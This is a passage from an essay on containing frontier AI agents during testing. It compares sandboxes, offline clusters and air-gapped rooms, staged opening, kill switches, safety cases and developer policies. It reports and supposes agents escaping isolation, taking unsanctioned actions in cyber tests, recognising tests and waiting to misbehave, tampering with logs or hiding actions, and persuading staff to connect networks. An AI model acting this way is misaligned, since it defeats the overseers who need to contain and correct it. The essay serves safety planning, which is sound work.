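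The result depends much more on how often the cluster fails than on how often the room does. Even if the room never failed, it would become the better choice only at $13.3 billion, instead of $14.8 billion. If the cluster failed 30% of the time, it would be no safer than the sandbox, and the room would become the better choice at about $1.7 billion. A developer who can investigate only one of these failure rates should therefore investigate the cluster's, for example by having people and other agents attack the cluster.

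### Where the rule goes wrong

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows the numbers the rule requires. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company described as "highly isolated", so a developer who applied the rule beforehand would probably have entered a low chance of failure. The 1% chance of an attempt could also be far too low for a cyber test, since one model took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs at AISI.

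A more capable system is also better at escaping, and it may be more likely to try. Suppose a stronger model has a 10% chance of trying, and an attempt would succeed 90% of the time from the sandbox, 30% from the cluster and 1% from the room. The room then becomes the better choice once an escape would cause about $140 million of damage, roughly a hundredth of the earlier figure. A developer therefore can't choose an isolation level once and keep it for every later model.

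Multiplying two averages can hide this connection. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak one would never try to get out and couldn't defeat the cluster. A strong one has a 2% chance of trying and a 6% chance of defeating the cluster. The averages are 1% and 3%, as in the example, and their product is 0.03%. But the real chance of an escape is twice that, half of 2% × 6%, or 0.06%.

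The cost of lost information is also easy to underestimate. If testing offline makes staff one percentage point more likely to miss a flaw that would do $1 billion of damage after release, the lost information has an expected cost of $10 million, twice the price of the room. The offline cluster has the same added cost, so with $1 billion at stake in the test itself, the sandbox would have the lowest total cost.

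A developer can still use the rule by trying a range of plausible numbers. If every set of numbers gives the same isolation level, the exact values don't matter. If the level changes, the developer has a reason to prefer the stricter one, because too much isolation wastes a few million dollars, while too little could cause permanent harm. But if developers can assume any amount of damage, however far-fetched, the rule would require a sealed room for every chatbot. They should therefore have some evidence, such as the abilities of the previous model, that the system could plausibly do the damage they assume.

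### Escape and theft need different measures

The rule so far covers only exposure from the system connecting to the outside. Outsiders can also steal the model, or an employee can leak it. Two systems show how much the right measures can differ. One is an agent that a developer wants to test on cyberattacks, built on a model whose weights are already public. The other is a new, secret model that answers chemistry questions in text and has no tools.

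| Measure | Cyber agent with public weights | Secret model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Essential, because the agent could attack other computers | Useful against remote theft |
| Alarms on the system's actions | Essential | Of little use |
| Encrypted weights | Of no use, because anyone can download them | Essential |
| Searches of staff as they leave | Useful mainly for finding drives the agent may have written to | Essential |
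| Shield | A backup in case of a forgotten radio | Useful against eavesdropping on emanations |

The example above treated the air gap and the shield as a single purchase, but a developer should price them separately. Suppose the shield accounts for $1 million of the $5 million and lowers the chance that somebody steals secrets worth $1 billion from 0.5% to 0.3%. For the secret model, the shield reduces expected losses by $2 million. The cyber agent has nothing to steal, so its shield would have to be worth $1 million as a backup alone.

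Measures against one kind of exposure can make the other worse. Live logs help staff catch a misbehaving agent, but each person given access to the logs could leak them.

Developers already list the two kinds of protection separately. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its model Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it listed isolated testing environments and restricted network access, as well as stronger protection and encryption for the weights. The two kinds overlap in one case, when an agent copies its own weights to an outside server, because that is both an escape and a theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore treats weight security as one of the barriers against the company's own models, alongside sandboxing in training and evaluations.

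A new frontier agent usually has secret weights and powerful tools, so the developer has to add the expected loss from theft to the expected loss from escape before comparing isolation levels.

### Opening a system in stages

The rule gives an answer for one moment, but the developer learns more with every test. In staged opening, a system starts in strict isolation, gains access as the evidence accumulates, and loses it again after a warning sign. This also recovers some of the information that an offline test misses, because the connected tests still take place, only later. A developer could use stages like these:

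| Stage | What the agent can reach | Evidence for moving on | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped room | Simulated targets and saved files | Many runs without an attempt to get out | The agent looks for a network or tampers with its logs |
| Offline cluster | More tools and a larger simulated world | Other agents attack the cluster and find no way out | The agent contacts another run |
| Filtered network | A few approved websites | The agent reports a blocked task instead of working around the block | The agent uses somebody else's password |
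| Internal use | Staff's code and the wider internet | Months of monitored work | The agent hides what it did |

If an agent completes n independent runs without an incident, its true incident rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). So 300 clean runs support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. Two linked servers with space for about 60 agents at once could complete 3,000 eight-hour runs in about 17 days, provided the agents could not influence one another.

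Test runs without incident are seriously limited as evidence of safety. An agent that recognises a test may wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 29 recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds at which work has to stop. Each stage should add only a little access, so that unexpected behaviour does limited damage.

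OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Some staff were using it internally when they saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Staged opening should work this way, but the failures also show that the evidence for the first opening was incomplete.

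### Closing again after a warning

Closing access has to be quick. After the September incident, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that can halt any model job in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once somebody ends the job, Control Room refuses all its requests. It also refuses every job's requests if it breaks down.

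An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue only seven more in 35 seconds, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. In September, a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, and according to OpenAI's account, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A written list of warning signs that always end a run would reduce this confusion more than a faster switch would.

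Servers in an air-gapped room could not use a central system of this kind, because every request to check whether a job may continue would fail. The room would need its own copy of the system, or just the power switch outside the door.

Some steps in reducing a system's isolation can't be undone. A developer can revoke a customer's access to a model on its own servers, but it can't take back weights the customer has downloaded. Publishing the weights should therefore come last and require the most evidence.

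A warning sign can also have more than one cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes unauthorised actions by the company's models during cyber tests to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. The models justified their actions with motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Correcting the network setting would fix only the security failure, so the models should not regain access just because it has been corrected.

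### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the next stage. One way to organise that decision is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and says safety cases can inform decisions about internal use.

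A safety case for a test might start with the claim that the agent can't harm anyone outside the room. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as "the agent has no route to the internet" and "staff will notice an attempt in time", and provides evidence for each.

The level of isolation changes what the developer has to prove. In a sandbox, the claim that the agent can't get out depends partly on the agent being too weak to find a flaw in the software. That argument is circular in a first test of a system with unknown abilities, because the developer is running the test partly to learn whether the agent can find such flaws. In an air-gapped room, the evidence comes mostly from inspecting cables, radios and one-way links, which staff can do before they run the model. The developer still has to argue that nobody will connect a cable during the test and that the agent won't persuade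 anyone to do so.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's current approach, published on November 18, is the clearest example of staged opening at a large developer. It has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

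In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and network isolation because it can't yet depend on the model to behave well. Its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have completed their safety training. In internal deployment, employees can give a model access to more of the internet and to the company's messaging system and code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's training and on live monitoring.

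These stages start with an offline cluster. The company's August rules for its most dangerous work add the useful principle that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI said it had designed its network controls this way. An ordinary offline cluster can fail to meet this standard, as OpenAI's did in September.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older policy, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of ability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. But staff may not know that a model has reached this level until they test it.

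The company's position on safety cases changed quickly. In September, it called them "an aspirational north star" and said it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines then covered only reinforcement learning. By November, Raj reports, every research job involving agents had to be linked to an approved safety case. How much protection this gives depends on how strict the approval is, which outsiders can't easily judge.

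The conditions for reopening are vaguer. Engadget reports that frontier training will stay offline until OpenAI's safeguards justify wider internet access, but gives no criteria for deciding when they do. OpenAI does set one precondition, that it must be able to prevent unauthorised access to the open internet at any time. A developer that sets its criteria in advance is less likely to relax them when a release is late.

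### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, from February 2026, requires a published plan for reducing risks and outside review of the company's risk reports, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic also gave up an earlier promise in this version, and would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

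thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change the contents at any time. It has since updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. The August risk report nonetheless has much in common with a safety case. It builds its argument about misaligned models from eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims, and describes a review before internal deployment. Anthropic names its own uncertainties too, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

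The change to Anthropic's promise shows that the cost in the decision rule depends partly on competitors. In a proposal from late 2026, OpenAI called for leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability, partly so that careful companies don't lose business. Developers would first show that people can monitor the system well enough.

### What RAND's security levels measure

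RAND defines security levels for AI models by the attackers each level should withstand. It designed its secure data centre for Level 5, which is meant to stop the most advanced government attackers. In its policy, Anthropic refers to Level 4 and recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including a company's chief executive.

These levels are about theft and tampering, so a test room needs a separate assessment of what the system inside can reach.

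### Whether any rule requires an air gap or a shield

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to require an air gap or a shielded room for testing. OpenAI's published rules call for sandboxes, virtual machines and network isolation. RAND can only recommend designs, and it did not intend its data centre design for first tests.

The shielding in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to a requirement, but the draft is voluntary and deals mainly with theft. The researchers' October appeal for physical disconnection isn't legally binding either.

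Government tests don't settle how much isolation a system needs. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August for voluntary cyber tests of advanced models. An evaluator who uses classified questions may have to work in a shielded facility, but the shielding would be there to protect the questions.

No known law requires an air gap or a shield for testing AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. Its processes for the most serious risks apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight. A new model in its first test has not yet been released or put into internal use, so these processes may not cover it when the developer knows least about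 it.
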